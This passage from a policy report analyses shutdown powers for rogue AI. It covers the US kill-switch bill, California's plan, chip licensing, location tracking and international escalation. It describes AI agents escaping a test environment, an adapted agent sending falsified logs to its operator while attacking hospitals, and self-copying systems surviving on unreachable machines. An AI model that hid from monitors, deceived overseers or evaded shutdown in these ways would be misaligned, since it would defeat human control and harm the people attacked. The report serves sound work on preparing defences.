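- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own parameters without permission.

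Only one of the four requires harm, so officials could act early. For instance, if a system obtained its own parameters, which would be a step towards copying itself elsewhere, the Secretary could respond before it made the copy. However, an incident must already have happened, so strong evidence that a system was about to escape would not be enough.

The definition also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face break-in began during such a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill might therefore not have covered the incident its sponsors cite as a reason for it.

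A court could probably decide that the exclusion does not apply. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the test was still under way when its agents were inside another company's systems. Legislators could settle the question by adding a sentence that says the exclusion ends when a system gets out of its test environment.

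### Which owners an order would reach

The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. A company is a covered entity if it operates such a system or a product that incorporates one, offers the system to others, and earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, counting its affiliates' earnings. Anyone who operates or supplies a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

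These conditions describe AI developers well but leave out many compute owners. The bill does not address most of the cases in this table, so the answers are interpretations of its definitions.

| Who runs or hosts the system | Would the bill cover it? |
|---|---|
| A large developer selling access to its own model | Yes |
| Microsoft, selling OpenAI's models from its own machines | Probably, if it earns enough from them |
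| A cloud company renting chips to a tenant that runs another firm's model | Probably not, because it sells computing and not the model |
| A data-centre operator supplying power and cooling | Probably not |
| A company running a downloaded model only for its own staff | No, because it does not offer the model to others |
| A small cloud selling access to an open-weight model | No, because it earns too little |
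| A university or a private person with no commercial purpose | No, because they are exempt |

Even a covered company might not be the right company to receive an order. Google would be a covered entity because of its own models, but if a tenant's model caused an incident on Google's chips, "the covered entity at issue" would more naturally mean the tenant or the model's developer. The Secretary could send separate orders to several covered companies involved in the same incident, but the bill does not give the Secretary power to order every owner hosting a dangerous system to stop it.

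*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, describes a scenario that illustrates this gap. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented space in a data centre. The adapted agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and sends the firm falsified logs that show nothing wrong. An order under the bill could apply to the model's developer, which cannot stop the agent because it controls neither the agent nor its machines. The order probably could not apply to the data centre, which is able to stop the agent. It would apply to the mid-sized firm only if that firm sold access to the agent and earned $500 million from it.

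The Secretary could narrow the gap in advance, because the bill requires the department to update its definitions of covered companies and systems every year. The department would have to consider how developers make their models' parameters available, which might lead it to cover some companies that run open-weight models. But it would also have to consider the burden on small businesses, and it could not write a new rule during an emergency.

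The owners the bill leaves out matter more for some threats than for others. If the bill covered five of the 20 owners in the earlier attack example, an order to those five would lower the chance of disaster by ten percentage points even if no one else acted. If the threat were a system that could spread again from any single owner's machines, the order would achieve little unless the other 15 also acted. It would make them slightly more willing to do so, because with L = 10c, each would need to be about 85% confident that each of 14 other owners would act, instead of 89% confident in each of 19.

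### What it would cost to disobey

A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for failing to maintain the required shutdown capability, and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger fine is more than the daily revenue of any company earning less than $7.3 billion a year, and about three times what a 100-megawatt data centre brings in each day. But Anthropic took in about $183 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so it would lose far less by paying the fine than by obeying an order that stopped all its revenue.

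Few companies would decide on that basis alone. An order to stop one model would usually cost a company only part of its revenue, and a company that defied the government during a disaster could expect lawsuits and lost customers. The Attorney General could also ask a federal court to intervene as soon as a violation seemed likely. In an emergency, this could matter more than the fine, because the Secretary could impose the fine only after notice and a chance for a hearing.

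The bill also forgives minor violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. This grace period is reasonable for paperwork, but a company might argue that failing to shut down a copy of a dangerous model was a technical defect. In July, OpenAI took nine days to find and stop the last version of the models behind the Hugging Face attack. In an emergency where a system is copying itself, even one day could be too long.

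### Two other proposals

Republican Senator John Kennedy has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require any company selling an advanced AI model in the United States to have a kill switch. The company, not the government, would decide when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The switch would make it easier for a company to stop its own model, but owners would still have the same reasons to wait for one another.

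On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill quickly by unanimous consent. Senator Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study it, but Kennedy rejected the proposal because another study could cause more delay. Kennedy calls his bill imperfect but necessary in The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*.

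California may go further. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September, directed a state agency to recommend by 16 November whether the law should require a kill switch for frontier models, with independent organisations regularly checking that it works. Newsom vetoed a bill containing a similar idea in 2024, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026).

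The agency's report recommended a tested shutdown capability and a state power to order its use. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, and would have to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat. An order would take effect at once, though a company could ask a court to suspend it. The state would have to lift the order once the immediate danger passed, and then investigate what happened.

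The state would step in only if a company refused or failed to contain the danger. This would leave the first decision with the people who know the system best, but it could waste time if officials and the company disagreed about whether the company was doing enough. A deadline, such as one hour after an official alert, would make it clearer when the state could step in.

California's plan also covers cloud companies more fully than the federal bill does. Developers would have to coordinate with their cloud providers on containment plans for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. But the state's report concedes that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable, and a developer cannot coordinate with a provider it doesn't know about.

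| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to stop | The company or the Secretary of Homeland Security | The company | The company first, then the state |
| When government may order a stop | After a covered incident | Never | When catastrophe is imminent or loss of control is a serious risk |
| When an order ends | Not stated | No government order to end | When the immediate danger has passed |
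| Status in early December 2026 | In a House committee | Failed to get fast-track approval | Awaiting legislation |

Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the current session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. He will then join the House Democratic leadership, which should help if he has to reintroduce it. Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. A bill generally needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, but overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. Wiblin thinks kill switches might attract majorities that large. President Trump has spoken favourably of being able to stop AI systems but has also encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s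 worst harms* (2026).

California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, supports a shutdown power, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect only in January 2028. The legislature could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds majority. If passed in a special session, it would take effect about three months after the session ended. Wiblin expects companies to challenge the plan in court on grounds of free speech, due process and the limits of a state's reach.

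### The June order that took Anthropic's models offline

The US government has already caused a company to withdraw an AI model without a law written for that purpose. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, officials had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get the model to find security flaws and show how to exploit them.

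The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals. But Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic brought the models back.

The order was therefore much broader in practice than on paper. The same could happen in an emergency if officials ordered a company to cut off one group of customers and the company could not tell that group from the rest. An order to spare hospitals would work only if the company already knew which accounts belonged to hospitals.

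The case shows that a company will withdraw its models under government pressure, but it is weak evidence about joint emergency action. The danger came from what users might do with the models, and neither model was trying to avoid a shutdown. Export law also suits threats that involve foreigners' access to technology, so it would be poorly suited to stopping an American company's agent from attacking American hospitals on American machines.

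### Cutting the electricity

In their white paper, Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state authorities in the United States could lawfully cut power to an uncooperative company's data centre quickly enough. If the companies refused to act, the realistic option would be a court order, which takes time. The paper adds that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

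Grid operators already disconnect some large customers when electricity demand threatens to exceed supply, to prevent a wider blackout. Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in 2025, covers data centres and other customers that draw at least 75 megawatts. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets their utility cut their power during such a shortage. The law also provides for a service that pays large customers to reduce demand when given at least 24 hours' notice.

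The equipment could be useful in an AI emergency because utilities would not need to send anyone to the site. But the legal trigger is a shortage of electricity, so a rogue AI system running on a grid with plenty of power would not meet it.

Backup generators are an even bigger problem. Under the Texas law, the grid operator can give large customers reasonable notice to switch to their own generators or use less power. Either choice relieves the grid, but switching to generators keeps the data centre running, which would defeat the purpose in an AI emergency. Colgan and colleagues report that backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Data centres commonly store enough fuel for at least a day. If an AI system needed six hours to set itself up elsewhere, that would be at least four times as long as it needed. An effective order would therefore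 have to cover the generators and batteries, and go to the building's operator as well as the utility.

Sites below 75 megawatts would also be exempt from a rule like the one in Texas. If each H100-class chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, a site just below that threshold could power about 50,000 chips, enough to run about 3,000 copies of a large model at sixteen chips per copy. The sites that could host a dangerous system are more numerous and harder to find than those that could have produced it.

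Cutting network connections would avoid some of the damage that a power cut would cause, but officials would have to reach every private company that connects the site to the internet. A single missed connection could leave the system online. Colgan and colleagues describe the existing legal powers for this as ill-suited, untested or both.

They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on machines officials can identify. If a system threatened civilisation, officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles anyway, and a system that could move faster than officials could find it would escape despite the power cut. The remaining cases are narrow, but they include their example of an agent on rented machines that its developer cannot control, where the firm running it sees only false logs.

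### Objections to a shutdown power

An order could harm people who don't know they depend on AI. Senator Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Lieu and Moran's bill would exempt most small medical products, but a hospital's software would still fail if it relied on a covered model that officials had ordered offline. The sponsors would address this with a graduated response, which would start with a slowdown where that was enough.

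The bill only partly accounts for the damage a shutdown could cause. The Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when deciding which shutdown capabilities to require. But a shutdown order would only have to be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which covers the danger from the AI system but not the damage from stopping it. Congress could add that damage to the proportionality test and require companies to keep an up-to-date list of critical customers.

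A government could also use the power against a company it disliked. This is a serious concern because the bill defines an incident broadly enough to include a model pursuing an unintended goal outside a test. OpenAI already plans to publish regular reports of its models behaving in unintended ways, and many of those cases might qualify. The Secretary would have to consult other officials but would not need their consent. The remaining restraints would be a proportionality requirement, a report to Congress and court review.

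The sponsors argue that the present situation is worse. In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), they say the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" in June, and Lieu calls for "clear authority and process". A dedicated law could set limits that export law lacks, but the bill would leave the Commerce Department's existing powers in place, so a government could still misuse them. California's conditions offer better protection because they require an imminent danger and end the order when the danger ends.

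Attackers might try to trigger a shutdown themselves. Neither the federal bill nor California's plan would give the government a shutdown control connected directly to companies' systems, so an attacker would have to break into a company's controls or send the company a convincing false order. California would require companies to test whether outsiders could reach the controls. The federal bill does not require such tests or provide a way to confirm that an order is real, although later rules could add both.

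The risk grows if no human has to approve a shutdown. Axios reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These could stop an attack in seconds, but someone who learned to imitate the warning signs could take a service offline just as fast. A company could limit the damage by letting software stop individual agents but requiring a person to approve shutting down a whole service.

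An order may also come too late. Under the federal bill, a company would have 15 days to report an incident. California's report recommends cutting the state's 15-day deadline to 48 hours for most serious incidents, with 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks. To act within hours, officials would still have to learn of the danger some other way. They would then have to establish the facts, consult other departments and find out which companies owned the machines.

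A government power to order shutdowns could slow down companies that would otherwise have acted on their own. A cloud company that cuts off a tenant on its own judgement may have to defend that decision to the tenant, so it may prefer to wait for an order and say it had no choice. To avoid encouraging this delay, a law could protect companies from customers' claims if they acted on reasonable evidence of an emergency before any order arrived.

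## Shutdown controls built into chips

AI chips now run until their owners stop them, so even a prompt shutdown order depends on every owner obeying it in time. Several proposals would avoid this problem with licensed chips, whose permission to run expires. A licensed chip would stop unless somebody renewed its permission, so its owner would have no decision to make during the emergency.

### How a licensed chip would work

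Licensing relies on digital signatures. A signer uses a secret key to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the message. The steps would be roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer stores the issuer's public key in the chip. The issuer could be the manufacturer itself, a government or a group of international bodies.
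2. The issuer writes a licence that states which chips it covers and when it expires, and signs it with the secret key.
3. The data centre passes the licence to the chip. With offline licensing, staff can load it by hand, so the chip never has to connect to the internet.
4. The chip checks the signature against the stored key, and the expiry date against a protected clock.
5. If both are valid, the chip runs until the licence expires. If no new licence arrives by then, the chip stops or slows to a crawl.

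Designers would have to decide whether a chip stops the moment its licence lapses or first gets a few minutes to save its work. The delay would protect a training run's progress, but a dangerous system could use it too. Either way, a lapse would do less damage than a power cut, because the building's ordinary processors, storage and cooling would keep running.

To be useful in an emergency, a chip would have to repeat its licence check while it runs. In 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, planned a bill to stop chips from booting without a proper export licence, Reuters reported. A check at startup could disable a smuggled chip, but a chip already running a dangerous system would continue until someone restarted it.

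Licences would also help if an attacker blocked all messages between owners, because chips that received no new licence would eventually shut down.

### Buterin's soft pause

In January 2025, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed an international version in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets it run only if three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all sign a permission each week. Any of the three could therefore stop the hardware by refusing to sign. Buterin wants to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years, giving people time to prepare for dangerous AI.

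The same signatures would work for every device, so the signers could not keep one machine running without keeping them all running. This prevents free riding. In the earlier example of 20 owners, each did better by staying online whatever the others did. Under Buterin's scheme no owner can stay online alone, so either everyone gains 3c or no one gains anything. Owners also no longer have to worry about shutting down in vain or losing customers to a competitor that kept its licensed chips running.

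A signature that works for all devices also makes favouritism harder. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of a disaster involving superintelligent AI, and he expects governments to exempt their own militaries from any safety law. Governments could write such exemptions into a legal shutdown order, but not into this signature. A government could still build unlicensed chips for its own use, so he also proposes random inspections.

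The drawback is that the signers could not exempt a hospital's AI service. They would have to stop nearly all industrial AI hardware to stop one dangerous system, so they would probably hesitate in all but the worst emergencies. Separate licences for hospitals would solve this, but then every government would have a reason to ask for one.

Weekly signatures would also be too slow for an emergency that lasts hours. If all licences expire at the same moment each week and the signers could decide to stop signing at any time, the chips would run for another three and a half days on average. If an AI system can spread in six hours, the chance that the licences would expire in time is 6/168, or about 4%. Hourly licences would stop the chips in time, but any failure of the signing system that lasted more than an hour would also stop them.

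A better design might keep the weekly licence and add a signed message that could stop most chips within minutes. Any chips the message failed to reach would stop when their licences expired. But Buterin proposed a different tool, meant to slow AI development for a year or more.

### Limits on training and plans for a halt

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to prevent the training of dangerously powerful models. It would combine controls in hardware, tracking of chips and their buyers, and rules on production and export. The hardware controls include offline licensing, caps on how much computing a chip or cluster can do, and fixed sets of chips that can work only with one another. The paper also mentions hardware that automatically shuts down a large cluster if the cluster exceeds a threshold.

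These limits would do little to stop a trained model from spreading. One threshold the paper mentions for clusters is 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips at roughly 10^15 each. If one copy of a large model needs sixteen of these chips, it uses about one six-thousandth of the permitted amount. Licences could stop that copy because they can apply to a chip no matter how little computing it does.

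Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, deal with emergencies in an appendix. They list four kinds of preparation:

- Find the hardware on which a rogue AI system is running, for example from its internet address. This could be very difficult or effectively impossible.
- Slow its spread by making cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms check who their customers are, and by fixing security flaws in advance.
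- Prepare last-resort shutdown measures. These are technically fairly simple if the system is confined to data centres, but may not be feasible if it has spread to personal computers.
- Build automatic cut-offs into stock markets, power grids and supply chains, so that one failure does not set off others.

For an AI system that has spread to personal computers, they suggest research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulses, and using cyber weapons. All three would harm many uninvolved people. Chip licences would not help here if they exempted consumer hardware, as Buterin wants.

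The paper also grades how ready each technology is. Controls inside chips get the lowest grade, which is for technologies without working prototypes. Data-centre controls, such as switches for the chips or limits on the connections between them, get the highest grade because they face no technological hurdles. A willing owner could therefore prepare a fast shutdown now. The chip controls would be for owners who are unwilling, unreachable or unknown.

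Barnett and colleagues think governments may take a halt seriously only after an emergency. If so, the first emergency would come before anyone had built the chip controls.

### Finding the chips

Location tracking is much further along. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that estimates a chip's distance from a server at a known location by timing the chip's reply to a signal. The reply includes a cryptographic proof of the chip's identity. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 5-millisecond round trip means the chip is within about 500 kilometres of the server. If the server were in Kuala Lumpur, that would rule out Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. Network congestion can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

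Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips. In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that customers install. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, Nvidia planned to offer the software on its newest Blackwell chips first and was exploring support for two older generations. Software can therefore add tracking to some chips already installed.

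On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool. The requirement covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Even if each processor were as powerful as three H100s, together they would amount to about 1.5% of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not said what happens to customers that refuse.

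Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval the Act needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has yet to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

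The Chip Security Act may be less strict than its name suggests. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-lawyer, quotes a March version of it in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. That version gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and would accept periodic inspections instead of electronic tracking. Rehman objects that it does not say the inspections must be unannounced. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that signals from the chip are the hardest option to evade. A Washington research centre also found them the cheapest.

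In an emergency, responders could use a register of chip locations to find out whom to call, but not what a chip was running. If a chip stopped responding, they would know only that it was missing. The act would not give anyone a way to switch a chip off, and it would leave out chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is.

Foster, who co-sponsors the act, wants to go further. Infobae reports that he will introduce a bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting.

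| Control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Switching off power or networks at a data centre | In use |
| Nvidia's location software | In use on more than 100,000 processors; compulsory for some foreign clouds |
| Tracking exported chips by law | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet passed |
| Location checks by signal delay | Demonstrated on H100 chips; Nvidia's software uses a similar method |
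| Licence check before a chip connects | Planned bill |
| Weekly signatures from international bodies | On paper |
| Computing caps and fixed sets of chips | On paper |

### How long it would take to replace today's chips

A licence check that an owner cannot easily remove would probably need new hardware, although software may be able to track older chips. The most common objection is that chips already sold lack that hardware. But their share of total AI compute would shrink quickly if the total kept growing as fast as forecasters expect.

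If the world's AI compute grows by a factor of G after all new chips start carrying the control, the older chips make up at most 1/G of the total. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts from 2025 that compute will grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold in about five, by 2030. The table applies those growth rates starting when all new chips carry the control. The last row assumes much slower growth for comparison.

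| Growth in AI compute | Time until 90% has the control | Time until 99% has it |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every two years | 2 years | 4 years |
| Hundredfold every five years | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 50% a year | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |

Reaching Buterin's target of 90–99% coverage would take two to five years at the forecast rates, plus the time to agree on a design and manufacture it. If every new chip had the control from the start of 2029, coverage would reach 90% in 2031 and 99% in 2033 or 2034. If 5% of new compute came from chipmakers that refused to take part, coverage would never rise above 95%.

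Buterin calls the pause a temporary stopgap because he expects laptops to be able to do whatever supercomputers could do about five years earlier. At the slower of the two forecast rates, the controls would also take about five years to cover 99% of AI compute. By then, some tasks that needed a supercomputer when the first controlled chips shipped would run on machines without the control.

A small share can also be a large number of chips. Chips sold by the end of 2025 could run about 1.25 million copies of a large model, at sixteen chips per copy, and if they all still worked, they could run just as many when they made up only 1% of the total. The control would greatly reduce the compute available for training new models long before it could contain a system that survives on any machine it can find. Governments could narrow the gap by requiring owners to keep older chips in registered data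 centres, where inspectors could check them.

### Objections to a central switch

A system that can stop most of the world's AI chips would be an obvious target for attack. Because all three of Buterin's bodies must sign, an attacker could cause a shutdown by keeping just one from signing for a week, but would have to compromise all three to keep chips running during a pause. Spare signing sites and a short grace period would help keep brief failures from stopping chips, though the grace period would also delay an intended shutdown. People may also find ways to tamper with the chips' controls, so any scheme would need inspections.

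The signers could also use the switch to gain power. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that measures like these would greatly expand international government authority over AI. Buterin's design limits this danger because the signers cannot threaten one country or company without threatening all the others, including their own supporters. A national licence like Foster's gives much less protection because the issuing government could refuse to renew a rival's licence.

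Nvidia rejects all hidden controls. In August 2025 it said that its products had no backdoors for remote access or control, and that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025). Its tracking software does not allow remote control of the hardware either, according to Parameter, a financial news site. A licence scheme need not be secret, and an issuer that can only withhold a signature cannot read a customer's data or run commands on its chips. But Nvidia's concern about vulnerability still applies, because a faulty update or a missing signature could stop thousands of services at once even if the design were public.

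The industry's claim that tracking may not work has become hard to defend. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could of course track the chips. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Its decision to require its own tracking tool is better evidence that tracking is feasible than Foster's account.

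Trade associations also want proof that tracking works at global scale before the law takes effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls this a catch-22 because only a global rollout could provide that proof. The demand for more testing is more reasonable for licensing, because a mistake could stop a chip rather than report the wrong location for it. Manufacturers could start in a few data centres with chips that slow down when a licence lapses, and make them stop completely only after the system had proved reliable.

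Buyers might also turn to other suppliers. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems, TRT World reports. Buying unlicensed chips is free riding too, because the buyer would benefit from everyone else's controls while keeping its own machines running. A rule for Nvidia alone would encourage this, so the rule would also have to cover chips from other makers and those that cloud companies design for themselves. Barnett and colleagues note that a few dozen advanced factories make AI chips, which would make such a rule easier to enforce.

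A critic quoted by Coinlive called Buterin's plan naive, saying countries would not obey it without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that the plan would be daunting but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult. He also argues for limits that apply equally to everyone, rather than limits that one side imposes on the other. Foreign buyers would probably accept a switch that also stops American chips more readily than one that only Washington controls.

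## Owners abroad and copies out of reach

A government can enforce a shutdown order only on owners within its reach, and an agreement binds only those who sign it. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, or about a million H100-equivalents. At sixteen chips per copy, that is enough to run more than 60,000 copies of a large model, and an American order could not stop them. An order would also do little about private machines running open-weight models, because nobody has a list of those machines.

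Some of the compute that Chinese companies use could be shut off from outside China, because they rent it abroad. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that at the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute will come from rented overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggled chips. The owner of a data centre in Malaysia could cut off a Chinese tenant without asking Beijing, but nobody outside China could cut off a smuggled chip.

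In November 2026 the United States tightened its limits on advanced chips for China, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If Chinese companies respond by running more of their work at home, foreign owners will have less power to stop that work in an emergency.

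### When a refusal matters

Suppose the owners of a tenth of the affected machines refuse to act and everyone else succeeds. The result depends on the emergency:

| Emergency | Effect of the refusals |
|---|---|
| An attack from many clouds at once | The attack continues at about a tenth of its strength, which its victims may be able to withstand |
| A dangerous training run | The run stops, unless the machines it needs belong to the owners who refuse |
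| A self-copying system that cannot get back into cleaned machines | The system survives on the remaining machines and can still do harm from there |
| A self-copying system that can get back in | The system spreads again |

In the last case, even a very successful shutdown only delays the system's spread. If the number of copies doubles every six hours, stopping 90% of them delays it by about 20 hours, and stopping 99% delays it by about 40. Owners would have to use that time to fix whatever flaw let the system in.

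Refusals also affect owners who would otherwise help. In the earlier example where 20 owners' efforts add up, two refusals would lower each remaining owner's gain from 3c to 2.6c, so a joint shutdown would still be well worth it. But if all 20 must act, one certain refusal leaves the other 19 with no reason to shut down. In that case, a single hostile state could undo an agreement among everyone else just by refusing to take part.

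### Copies on private machines

Open-weight models greatly increase the number of people who would have to cooperate, and governments may be reluctant to restrict these models. Roytburg reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that Beijing is using open-source AI to win over other countries.

Suppose 10,000 people and companies have downloaded a dangerous model, and each has a 99.9% chance of deleting it when asked. On average, ten copies would remain. If every copy contributed a little to an attack, removing 99.9% of them would nearly eliminate it. But if any surviving copy could start the spread again, the effort would almost certainly fail, because the chance that all 10,000 owners comply is about 0.005%.

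A large model needs more chips than most people have at home, and an unused copy does no harm. The greater risk comes from copies that attackers run on rented or stolen machines, and from smaller models that fit on ordinary hardware. Defenders can protect the targets even when they can't reach the copies. GLM 5.3 built its Firefox attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Delivering fixes faster would therefore protect users against every copy of the model, including unknown ones, without the cooperation of the people running them.

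### How blame changes the response

States may refuse to cooperate because they suspect one another of causing the emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times, beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, participants played the senior American officials who advise the President on national security. Across the four runs, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, seven of whom had held top posts, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

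In the first turn, a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks, but nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading worldwide and taking over factories, and their motive was unknown.

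What participants recommended depended on whom they blamed:

- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

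Participants saw these responses as incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. A wrong guess in the first days could lead a government that would have cooperated to refuse.

Some steps made sense whoever was to blame, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. One advantage of joint emergency action by compute owners is that they could isolate machines while governments were still arguing about who was responsible.

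Speed would matter. Smith and colleagues report that many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the rogue agents had spread so widely. All four groups also wanted a back channel to Beijing set up before the crisis. Participants in one run pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so leaders would need a secure way to talk.

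Everyone in the exercise played an American official, so it did not test whether Beijing would cooperate. In the second turn, participants also learned the cause with a certainty that real officials might never have. But a week of confusion is realistic. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection between their investigations 11 days after the attack began, and they had much less reason to distrust each other than Washington and Beijing do.

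### When to alert other governments

Officials need to know which incidents justify asking another government for help. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for officials to work through in order, leading to one of three decisions: escalate the incident if containing it requires international coordination, alert other countries if they need information or support, or discard it if it needs no international response.

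Officials would consider how severe the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders and whether anyone can reverse it. But three kinds of event would justify escalation before any confirmed harm:

- An AI system helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- A model's parameters leak or someone steals them.
- A developer loses control of its system.

The precedent for early escalation is a World Health Organization rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues think early escalation makes sense when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. A system copying itself from one owner's machines to another's could easily meet all three conditions.

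Of the ten incidents used to test the criteria, five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no international response. A state-sponsored hacking campaign that used AI went straight to escalation. A case of "strategic misalignment" by an autonomous agent, classed as a loss-of-control incident, led only to an alert. A case of military AI targeting was discarded because the criteria respect existing legal exclusions for military uses. This exclusion could be a serious gap between rivals, who may worry most about each other's military systems.

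The criteria also let officials group small incidents that share a cause. This would help if an AI system did a little damage in each of many countries and no single government saw enough to raise an alarm. But someone would first have to collect comparable reports from those countries. Gomez and colleagues found that gaps in data and definitions lead to missed incidents, however good the triggers are.

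China already has emergency arrangements that could supply some of those reports. Its National Emergency Response Plan, released in February 2025, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026). In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines for companies that offer generative AI services. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divide emergency work into the four phases that China uses for natural disasters:

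1. prevention and preparedness
2. monitoring and early warning
3. response and rescue
4. recovery and reconstruction.

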